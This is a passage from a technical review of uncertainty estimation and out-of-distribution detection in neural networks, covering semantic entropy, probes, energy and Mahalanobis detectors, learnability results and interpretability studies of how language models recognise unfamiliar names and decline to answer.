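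One experiment shows how much the methods differ in what they detect. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and used their epistemic uncertainty to identify red ones. SNGP reached an AUROC of 0.976 and the ensemble 0.968. The researchers then matched the red and white wines for distance from the training data, leaving only unusual combinations of properties to distinguish them. SNGP fell to 0.547, close to guessing, and the ensemble to 0.666. (Other researchers argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting outliers in the first place.)

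Another response is to calculate the two estimates separately. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble to estimate epistemic uncertainty and a separately learned output to estimate ambiguity. The epistemic score tracked prediction errors, while the ambiguity score was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. Mucsányi and colleagues had found something similar on ImageNet, where a distance-based outlier score and an ordinary network's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.15. It therefore seems possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but applying the formula to one set of predictions does not reliably do so.

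### Semantic entropy in language models

In language models, the choice of words adds another kind of spread. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" divide the probability among them even if the model is in no doubt about the city. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, remove this effect in three steps:

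1. They sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Another language model, or a smaller program trained to judge implication, compares the answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other.
3. They calculate the entropy of the groups instead of the individual answers.

In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model's five answers to a multiple-choice question were D, A, B, D and C. D has a share of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. Five identical answers would have given 0. The system treated anything above 1.34 bits as doubtful, so it passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

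Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and task. Semantic entropy identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for P(True). The grouping sometimes fails. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted these as different answers and wrongly flagged the response.

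The signal is weaker on tasks that require more reasoning. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, measured average AUROCs of 0.80 on trivia and 0.66 on open-ended exam questions across seven small models. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested three models that reason at length before answering. Semantic entropy scored 0.66 to 0.69, and counting the tokens in the response scored 0.68 to 0.70, because wrong answers tended to be longer.

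Semantic entropy also doesn't separate ambiguity from ignorance. It measures the total spread over meanings, the left side of the entropy formula, rather than the disagreement between models. A model that can name dozens of French cities will have high semantic entropy when a user asks for one. Nessim's objection that ignorance looks like a choice between acceptable answers therefore still applies, although differences in wording no longer add to the entropy.

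*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that uncertainty methods for language models work best on questions with a single right answer. When several answers are acceptable, correct responses get high uncertainty scores. Ambiguous questions can also produce misleadingly low scores, because the model settles on one interpretation. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding information about a question's ambiguity improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested, though the method needed training questions labelled for ambiguity.

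### Predicting semantic entropy from one pass

Calculating semantic entropy from ten samples takes ten runs of the model, so it doesn't show that the information exists within a single run. To test whether it does, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024, *Semantic Entropy Probes*) sampled ten answers to each question, calculated the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations at a single token. They tried the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and a token at the end of a finished answer.

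The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 at the end of the answer, depending on the model and dataset, and did only slightly worse before the answer. Some of the highest values came from a medical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. These have few possible answers, so a probe could do well just by recognising the type of question.

Another test makes that explanation less likely in general. The researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised one model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, even though it was trained without such passages. The activations therefore contain information about how much the model's answers would vary. Because the researchers changed the input rather than the activations, the test doesn't show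 whether the model uses this information.

A probe that predicts semantic entropy may not predict errors, so Kossen and colleagues also measured how well the probes identified wrong answers. On familiar datasets, they did about as well as probes trained directly on right and wrong answers. On new datasets, their AUROC was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than that of the directly trained probes, but still lower than that of sampling. On trivia questions, Phillips and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.759 for the probe and 0.804 for sampling, which used 32 samples per question and at least ten times the computation.

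Probes trained on right and wrong answers often transfer badly to other datasets or tasks. In Braun and colleagues' tests, a linear probe trained on 256 marked answers had an average AUROC between 0.75 and 0.81 on questions from the same benchmark, and between 0.62 and 0.66 on other benchmarks. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, 2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of answers by reliability. For short answers from one Llama model, a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 on data similar to its training data, and 0.32 when it was trained on a single dataset from a different task. The probability the model assigned to its whole answer, which requires no probe training, scored 0.57.

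Stacey and colleagues also found that new linear probes could still perform well when trained separately on each dataset. The information was still present, but its relationship to the activations had changed. A probe's failure to transfer between datasets is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks information about its errors, though it does count against the idea that one fixed pattern of activations marks every kind of error.

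### Errors repeated in every sample

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar acknowledged this in a University of Oxford announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question and separated errors that appeared in every sample from those that varied. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but the repeated errors with only 0.36 to 0.54. Values below 0.5 are possible because the researchers selected the repeated errors for having no variation, while some correct answers did vary. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more.

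Common misconceptions can cause such errors. On questions about them, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and between 0.77 and 0.92 for probes trained to recognise correct answers. Tan and colleagues' probes likewise detected repeated errors with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset. The activations can therefore contain evidence of an error even when the model's answers do not vary.

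A second model can help detect repeated errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. Tan and colleagues had a second model process each answer. Combining a probe of the second model's activations with the original probe raised the AUROC for repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. As with a deep ensemble, part of that signal comes from outside the network that made the mistake.

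## Outlier detection from a network's outputs and activations

Uncertainty estimates mostly measure doubt about which answer is right, whereas an outlier detector checks whether an input resembles the training data at all. The detector gives each input a score, and ordinary code outside the network rejects the input if the score is past a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. This false acceptance rate is 0% for a perfect detector and 95% for one that guesses at random.

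### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* proposed in 2016. Its digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Confidence on real digits was usually higher, so ranking inputs by confidence separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The score also detected errors on familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.97 for digits and 0.87 for CIFAR-100. It did worst on unfamiliar inputs that closely resembled the training data. For a network that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but 0.61 on weblogs, which are closer to newspapers in style.

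Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In the cat-and-dog network, logits of 3 and 1 give "cat" a probability of 88%, and so would logits of 1 and −1. The energy score keeps the overall size that softmax discards:

E(x) = −log Σ_k e^(f_k(x))

where f_k(x) is the logit of class k. The first pair of logits has an energy of −3.13 and the second has −1.13. Lower energy counts as more familiar, because familiar inputs tend to have larger logits.

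In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) compared a CIFAR-10 photograph with a picture of a house number. The classifier's confidence was 1.00 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, switching from softmax to energy reduced the false acceptance rate from 51% to 33%. The AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, so most of the benefit came near the strict threshold. On pictures of textures, the AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

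Using energy does not prevent errors on extremely large inputs either. The animal with scores of 20 and 10 has logits of 30 and 10 and an energy of −30, so the detector would rate it as far more familiar than the ordinary animal.

### Distance from the training features

The Mahalanobis detector uses a network's features instead of its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, apply it to a finished classifier without retraining it:

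1. They run the training images through the network and record the features f(x) at one layer.
2. They calculate the average features μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages.
3. For a new input, they measure the distance to each class average and keep the smallest.
4. They repeat this at other layers and add up the scores, with a weight for each layer.

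With the sign reversed so that higher means more familiar, the score at one layer is

M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in features that normally vary little. Suppose two features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that differs from the cat average by 2 in only the first feature is at a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. If it differs by 2 in only the second feature, the squared distance is 2²/0.25 = 16.

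Lee and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier shown house numbers. The highest softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.899, the distance at the last hidden layer had 0.939, and the combination of layers had 0.984. Part of the last improvement required extra data, because they set each layer's weight by training a small classifier on validation examples.

### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure changes the network itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took finished classifiers and trained them further on familiar images mixed with a large, varied collection of other images. For the familiar images, they used ordinary log loss. For each outlier x′, they added the penalty

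−(λ/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)

where K is the number of classes, p_k is the probability of class k and λ sets the strength. The penalty is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. With two classes and λ = 1, it is 0.69 for a 50/50 output and 2.31 for a 99/1 output.

The networks then became less confident on kinds of outlier that had not appeared in training. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average AUROC of the highest softmax probability rose from 0.893 to 0.978, and for one trained on 200 ImageNet classes it rose from 0.649 to 0.922. A house-number classifier that had seen only natural photographs as outliers could detect emojis and letters from street signs. However, the choice of training outliers mattered. When they were images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised the look of the noise and detected new outliers no better than before.

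### Likelihood from a generative model

Researchers can also detect outliers without the classifier, by training a generative model to estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution and rejecting inputs with a low likelihood. However, Hendrycks and colleagues observed that a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs could assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports the same failure and concludes that likelihoods alone cannot identify the training set or inputs like it. The models seemed to capture low-level pixel statistics more than the content of the pictures.

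| Detector | What it measures | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | Confidence in one label | Already in the network's output |
| Energy | Overall size of the logits | Already in the logits, though training can strengthen it |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the nearest class average | Already in the features, combined with stored averages |
| Outlier exposure | Confidence in one label | Added by further training |
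| Generative likelihood | Probability of the input | A separate model |

### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier are unreliable because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. A network can tell cats from vehicles by features that dogs share, so this training did not reward it for learning how cats differ from dogs. The network's features for cats and dogs overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

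In a smaller study consistent with this, *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) found that two ImageNet classifiers produced clearly different activation patterns for roads in India and Turkey, but nearly identical ones for sleeping and standing cats. They suggest that ImageNet training does little to make a network separate poses. Microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, produced less consistent patterns than cats, dogs or cars, so activations do differ for some unfamiliar subjects. The study used only about 100 images of each subject and did not test a detector.

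Li and colleagues estimated how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector doesn't have the unfamiliar images to train on. The familiar images came from ImageNet, and the unfamiliar ones came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Even with the largest model, a transformer pretrained on an internet-scale collection of images, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is a perfect score.

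Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible error, a term sometimes misread as the share of images the oracle gets wrong. The word "irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle uses only the last hidden layer and bases its decision on a single weighted sum. A more flexible classifier, or one that uses earlier layers, might do better.

Ordinary detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, partly because they have to compare all the features without knowing which ones matter. In four smaller models, restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those combinations required access to the unfamiliar images. In one model, the combinations that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures or pictures of plants and animals.

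Another problem for detectors based on logits is that a network can be uncertain about the label of a familiar input or confident about the label of an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network can reasonably be uncertain which label applies. Logit scores separated these familiar photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were as confident about pictures of stripes as about familiar images, and every logit score detected the stripes about as well as guessing would.

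Across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar images, an average of 66.5% of the images were wrongly accepted as familiar when scored by the highest softmax probability. The rates for energy and two similar scores were also above 60%. The largest model did better, accepting 56% of ImageNet-OOD images when scored by softmax probability and 45% when scored by the highest logit.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the sentences came from image captions, a source absent from its training data, the false acceptance rate was between 95% and 96%, no better than guessing. However, the test used the same three labels as the training data, so the model could have been right about many of the captions, and high confidence would have been appropriate despite the unfamiliar source.

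Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty also matters much less for detecting errors. When a network gives two labels similar probabilities, it is more likely to choose the wrong one, so uncertainty about the label is a suitable signal of error on familiar inputs. The criticism by Li and colleagues concerns unfamiliar inputs.

### Why the usual remedies fall short

One proposed remedy is to measure epistemic uncertainty, for example with an ensemble. But adding familiar data also shrinks this uncertainty for some kinds of input that the data never included. In the SNGP example, an input that shared its only feature with 99 training inputs had a variance of 0.01. If the training inputs were cats and the new input was an airplane, training on 9,999 cats instead of 99 would reduce the variance to 0.0001 without teaching the model anything about airplanes.

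With unlimited familiar data, the uncertainty about the weights would vanish, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues trained a last-layer Laplace approximation to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and confirmed that its outlier detection worsened as the training set grew, approaching that of a network with a single set of weights. The argument is weaker for inputs with features that never occur in training, because more familiar data do not reduce the uncertainty about those features' weights.

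Outlier exposure can lower a network's confidence on inputs it should handle. Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with outliers. The second was better at detecting most kinds of new object, though not handwritten digits. But its accuracy fell by over 10% on familiar objects under changed conditions, such as blur, noise or photographs from another collection. Its accuracy on ordinary familiar images fell too.

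Hendrycks and colleagues had set λ so that the effect on accuracy was negligible. They trained already trained classifiers on outliers for only ten further passes through the data, whereas Li and colleagues trained for 100, which may explain part of the difference. The result comes from one small network design, so the accuracy loss may differ in other networks. The conflict is more general, because a network trained to assign low confidence to everything unfamiliar will also assign low confidence to the cartoon cat.

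Adding an "unfamiliar" class works only if the outliers used in training resemble those that come later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It could detect bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Rashid and colleagues obtained much better results with an extra class by training on a separate collection of outliers and testing on natural images.

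Generative likelihood is unreliable because it measures only half of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

A generative model of the training data estimates an input's density under the training distribution, but not its density among outliers. If that second density varies between inputs, an input can be improbable under the training distribution and still be more likely to have come from it than to be an outlier.

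Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar numbers drawn from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, even though −2 is almost certainly familiar, and its likelihoods separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.86. A worse model that centres the familiar numbers far below 0 separates the groups better, with an AUROC of 0.92, because it gives larger numbers lower likelihoods.

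The same thing happened with features from an ImageNet classifier. When Li and colleagues made a generative model fit the familiar features less well, its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Likelihood also depends on distinctions that may be irrelevant to detecting outliers. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, but this difference doesn't help identify airplanes as outliers.

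### How well detectors do in practice

A false acceptance rate of 66.5% is poor, but far below the 95% expected from guessing. A high false acceptance rate can occur alongside a high AUROC. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a detector using the highest softmax probability accepted 51% of unfamiliar images, yet it ranked a familiar image above an unfamiliar one 91% of the time. The false acceptance rate depends on the most doubtful 5% of familiar images, so a few ambiguous ones can raise it sharply.

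*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared seven existing detectors on eight sets of new objects, with ImageNet as the familiar data. The best average AUROC was 0.89 for both a convolutional network and an image transformer, but no detector exceeded 0.73 on SSB-Hard, the most difficult set. The Energy detector averaged 0.87 for the convolutional network but only 0.71 for the transformer. On handwritten digits, its score for the transformer was 0.53, which is close to guessing.

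More varied training improves detection because it leads a network to learn more features. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. But one of the largest gains came from pretraining some of the best models on ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-OOD was drawn from that larger collection, so these models had probably already learned about many of the supposedly new objects. Pretraining is still a practical remedy in such cases, but it works by making more objects familiar to the network.

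### Information in the middle layers

The oracle and most detectors use only the end of the network, where information that doesn't help with classification may already be weak. Karmacharya and colleagues examined earlier layers with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often interpret these features as concepts, such as a spider's web or yellow and orange colours.

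The researchers trained one autoencoder for each of several layers, using only familiar images and leaving the classifier unchanged. They calculated the average sparse features of each class. For a new image, the detector compares the features at each layer with the average for the predicted class, then averages the similarities across layers. A low average similarity suggests that the image lacks the features typical of that class.

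For the transformer, this method had an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best existing detector, and reduced the false acceptance rate to 26%. The gain was uneven:

| Unfamiliar images | Best existing detector for that set | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 0.726 | 0.726 |
| NINCO | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.972 | 0.964 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.924 | 0.929 |
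| Textures | 0.925 | 0.953 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.947 | 0.986 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| COVID scans | 0.961 | 0.981 |

The largest gains were on images that look very different from ordinary photographs, and there was almost no gain on the two hardest sets, SSB-Hard and NINCO. For the convolutional network, the average AUROC was 0.896, compared with 0.893 for the best existing detector, and the false acceptance rate was slightly worse. Middle layers therefore add information about unusual appearance, but these results give little reason to expect them to solve the problem of the dog that looks like a cat.

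The best layer also varied with the kind of change. Textures and distorted photographs were easier to separate in earlier layers, while NINCO images were easiest to separate at the final layer. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) likewise found that early layers of a medical model that matches images with text worked best for images of tissue, where fine texture is important.

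Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, found that in most of the models they tested, no middle layer consistently beat the last one. Combining layers helped with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. For one version of CLIP, the average false acceptance rate fell from 42% to 31%. Most of the drop came from textures, where the rate fell from 57% to 26%, but on one set of scenes it rose from 37% to 46%.

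Ordinary classifiers hardly benefited from combining layers in that study, which seems to conflict with the result for sparse features. The difference may come from how the researchers read the layers. Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed middle-layer activations through the network's own final layer, which was trained on a different kind of input. Karmacharya and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for each layer. In their tests, adding raw middle-layer activations also improved a search for similar training examples but sometimes worsened a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, so a layer can contain information that only some methods can use.

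### When detection can be learned at all

The failures described so far are those of particular methods. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues ask when any method that learns only from familiar data could succeed. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm approaches the best possible detector as the number of familiar examples grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

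Outlier detection is not learnable in general if the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, and half of all new inputs are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar ones lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the best detector rejects that interval, including a tenth of the familiar inputs. If they lie between −0.6 and −0.4, the best detector rejects that interval instead. The training data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

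Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that for some collections of distributions, no algorithm can learn to detect outliers, even when the distributions don't overlap. A finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and without further assumptions, any gap could contain either familiar or unfamiliar inputs.

A minimum distance between familiar data and outliers solves this. If they are more than a distance τ apart, a detector can safely accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. With τ = 0.1 and enough training numbers between −1 and 1, it would accept every number in that range and reject 3. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this detector's error approaches zero as the training data grow. If the familiar data also lie within a region of limited size, they can say in advance how many examples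 are enough. Detection is also learnable if the two distributions don't overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly.

These conditions help explain the mixed results. Handwritten digits differ greatly from ordinary photographs by almost any useful measure, but a network trained only to separate cats from vehicles can produce very similar features for dogs and cats. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, but that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere.

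The theorems apply to any algorithm that learns only from familiar examples, including one that stores all its training data and searches it for every new input. The obstacle is therefore a lack of information about what unfamiliar inputs will be like. Reordering the layers, or adding a loop or a memory, would not supply that information.

### Whether a detector reveals a mechanism

An external detector can show that a network contains information about whether an input is unfamiliar, but not that the network uses it. For example, adding 2 to both logits of the cat-and-dog network lowers the energy score by 2 but leaves every probability the same. The network's answer and confidence therefore cannot depend on such a shift, however well it identifies outliers.

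Like COSTARR, the Mahalanobis distance and the sparse features depend on stored averages and a comparison made outside the network. A separate generative model is even further from being an internal mechanism, because its success or failure is not evidence about the classifier.

After training with outlier exposure, a network tends to spread its probabilities more evenly when given an unfamiliar input. This happens within an ordinary forward pass, so the network itself uses information about unfamiliarity. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this change in output but did not locate the component responsible. Their result shows that training can add a response to outliers, but not that ordinary training creates one.

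Evidence from a causal intervention is still missing for ordinary classifiers. While a classifier is running, researchers could change the sparse features that distinguish unfamiliar images and check whether its confidence changes in the expected direction. Karmacharya and colleagues did not alter the classifier, and they describe the differences they found between layers as diagnostic, not causal.

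## How language models separate known from unknown subjects

Experiments on language models, mostly using names, provide the causal evidence that is missing for ordinary image classifiers. A question about an obscure athlete has the same form as one about a famous athlete, so the name is the main clue to whether the model has learned the answer.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from a public database. They had Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, complete statements about each one, such as who directed a film. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

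They then used sparse autoencoders to express the activations at the last token of each name as a combination of features. For each feature, they subtracted the share of known names that activated it from the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.7 for players. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of subject. To find features for known names, they reversed the subtraction and ranked the features the same way.

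The features that best separated known from unknown subjects were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of subject. One was active on the known subjects "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown", on "20 Angry Men" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers used steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activations x:

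x_new = x + αd

The researchers asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown subjects, some of which it normally declined to answer. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, it declined almost all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

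The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads carry facts from the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins, and these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention, even for known names.

### A default towards declining

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for the model's ordinary units, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no definitive record of him. For Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". They explain the difference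 as follows:

1. Any text laid out as a conversation with the assistant activates "can't answer" features, which promote an apology.
2. A personal name activates "unknown name" features by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. A familiar name also activates features specific to that person, which activate "known answer" features.
4. The "known answer" features suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features.
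5. Meanwhile, the word "sport" activates features that promote the name of a sport. The model names one if the "can't answer" features are too weak to prevent it.

Suppose a "can't answer" unit computes relu(2 − 3F), where F is the strength of the familiar features. Its activation is 2 for an unknown name (F = 0) and 0 for a famous one (F = 1). If the push towards answering has a strength of 1, the model declines to answer about the unknown name and answers about the famous one. The model declines by default because the unit has a positive bias of 2, and the unit doesn't need a list of known names.

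Dietterich and Guyer proposed a similar mechanism for image classifiers, in which a new object stands out because it lacks familiar features. In the language model, the absence of familiar features also changes what the model does.

When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in a prompt about Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing those features in a prompt about Michael Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features for Jordan was not enough to make the model decline.

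The circuit also helps explain one kind of made-up answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar even though the model could not recall a paper. The model declined to answer once the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and co-author of the study, the model declined without intervention, and none of these features was active.

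In the single-unit example, Karpathy might have F = 0.5, which would leave the "can't answer" activation at 0.5, too weak to stop an answer. A familiar name weakens this activation whether or not the model has learned the particular fact, so the circuit detects unfamiliar subjects better than it detects errors.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to publish successful cases. The substitute model only approximates the real one, and it takes the attention shares as given. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The evidence shows that this pathway can make the model decline or answer, but not how much of the model's ordinary behaviour depends on it.

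### Effects at normal strength

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested this concern on the Gemma 2 2B features from Ferrando and colleagues. The original results held up. On 800 names, the known-name feature separated known from unknown subjects with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-name feature did so with an AUROC of 0.75. When steered with the unknown-name feature, the model declined 79% of questions about unknown subjects, up from 33%.

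That steering adds a vector about twice the normal size of the activations. Che and Li therefore also set the unknown-name feature to a value near the top of its natural range, at the name's last token only. The share of questions the model declined rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting the feature far above its natural range raised the share by 12 points.

The same weakness in the known-name feature appeared in tests on games and other subjects with two names, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", also called "BFP4F". Using the common name instead of the rare one raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all the activations at that point from the common-name run into the rare-name run recovered 10.6 points of that gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it.

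Familiarity might still affect behaviour through many features together. To test this, Che and Li took the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names, which gives a single direction that combines these features. They then paired questions about known subjects with questions about unknown ones and swapped their activation values along this direction. Without the swap, the models declined questions about unknown subjects more often than questions about known ones, by 28 points in Gemma and 45 in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how much of that gap each swap accounted for.

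| Component | Gap reproduced by giving known names the "unknown" value | Gap removed by giving unknown names the "known" value |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Pooled direction, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Pooled direction, Llama | 89% | 7% |

None of the single features had an effect clearly different from zero. In Llama, setting the pooled direction to a value that occurs naturally was almost enough to make the model treat a known subject as unknown. Removing that value from unknown subjects had little effect, perhaps because other components carried the same information, as in the self-repair experiments. These results support a mechanism that works at normal strength but is spread over many features and possibly several tokens. The published features are at most a small part of it.

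### Familiarity without refusal

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve models from four families on 1,200 real Polish names and 240 invented ones. In every family, a probe could separate real from invented names before the model began its answer. Only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. Steering it one way along a familiarity direction raised the share of well-known names it declined to answer about from 24% to 100%, and steering it the other way lowered the share for unknown names from 73% to 0%.

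The other models contained similar information but answered anyway. One of them, Qwen3-14B, was right only 16% of the time even for the most popular tenth of the names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also reports that some models often declined to answer about little-known people, while others always produced a confident biography. Recognising a name and declining to answer are therefore separate abilities.

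Even in a model that declines, the direction that best separates known from unknown subjects may have little influence. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that a probe on Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated invented from real subjects. But adding the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model decline less often, not more. Another direction that separated the groups well was almost at right angles (about 83°) to the direction that produces a refusal.

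Rotating the detection direction by 15° towards the refusal direction worked much better. The model then declined 73% of questions about obviously invented subjects and 60% of questions about plausible invented ones, while wrongly declining 1.8% of questions about real ones. Galeone and colleagues read the activations at the end of the question, whereas Ferrando and colleagues read them at the name, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

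Some refusals also depend on simpler cues than familiarity. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which declined 147. All 147 concerned events after its training data ended, and nearly all the questions about such events named a year. The model declined none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, although it got two thirds of them wrong.

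When Kazei pushed the model's activations along one direction, most made-up answers began like refusals, with openings such as "As...". Only about a third of these became complete refusals, and the share was the same when Kazei supplied the opening words and left the activations alone. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into made-up answers but left correct answers intact. The direction seems to control how this model starts a reply and not its knowledge.

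### Neurons that regulate confidence

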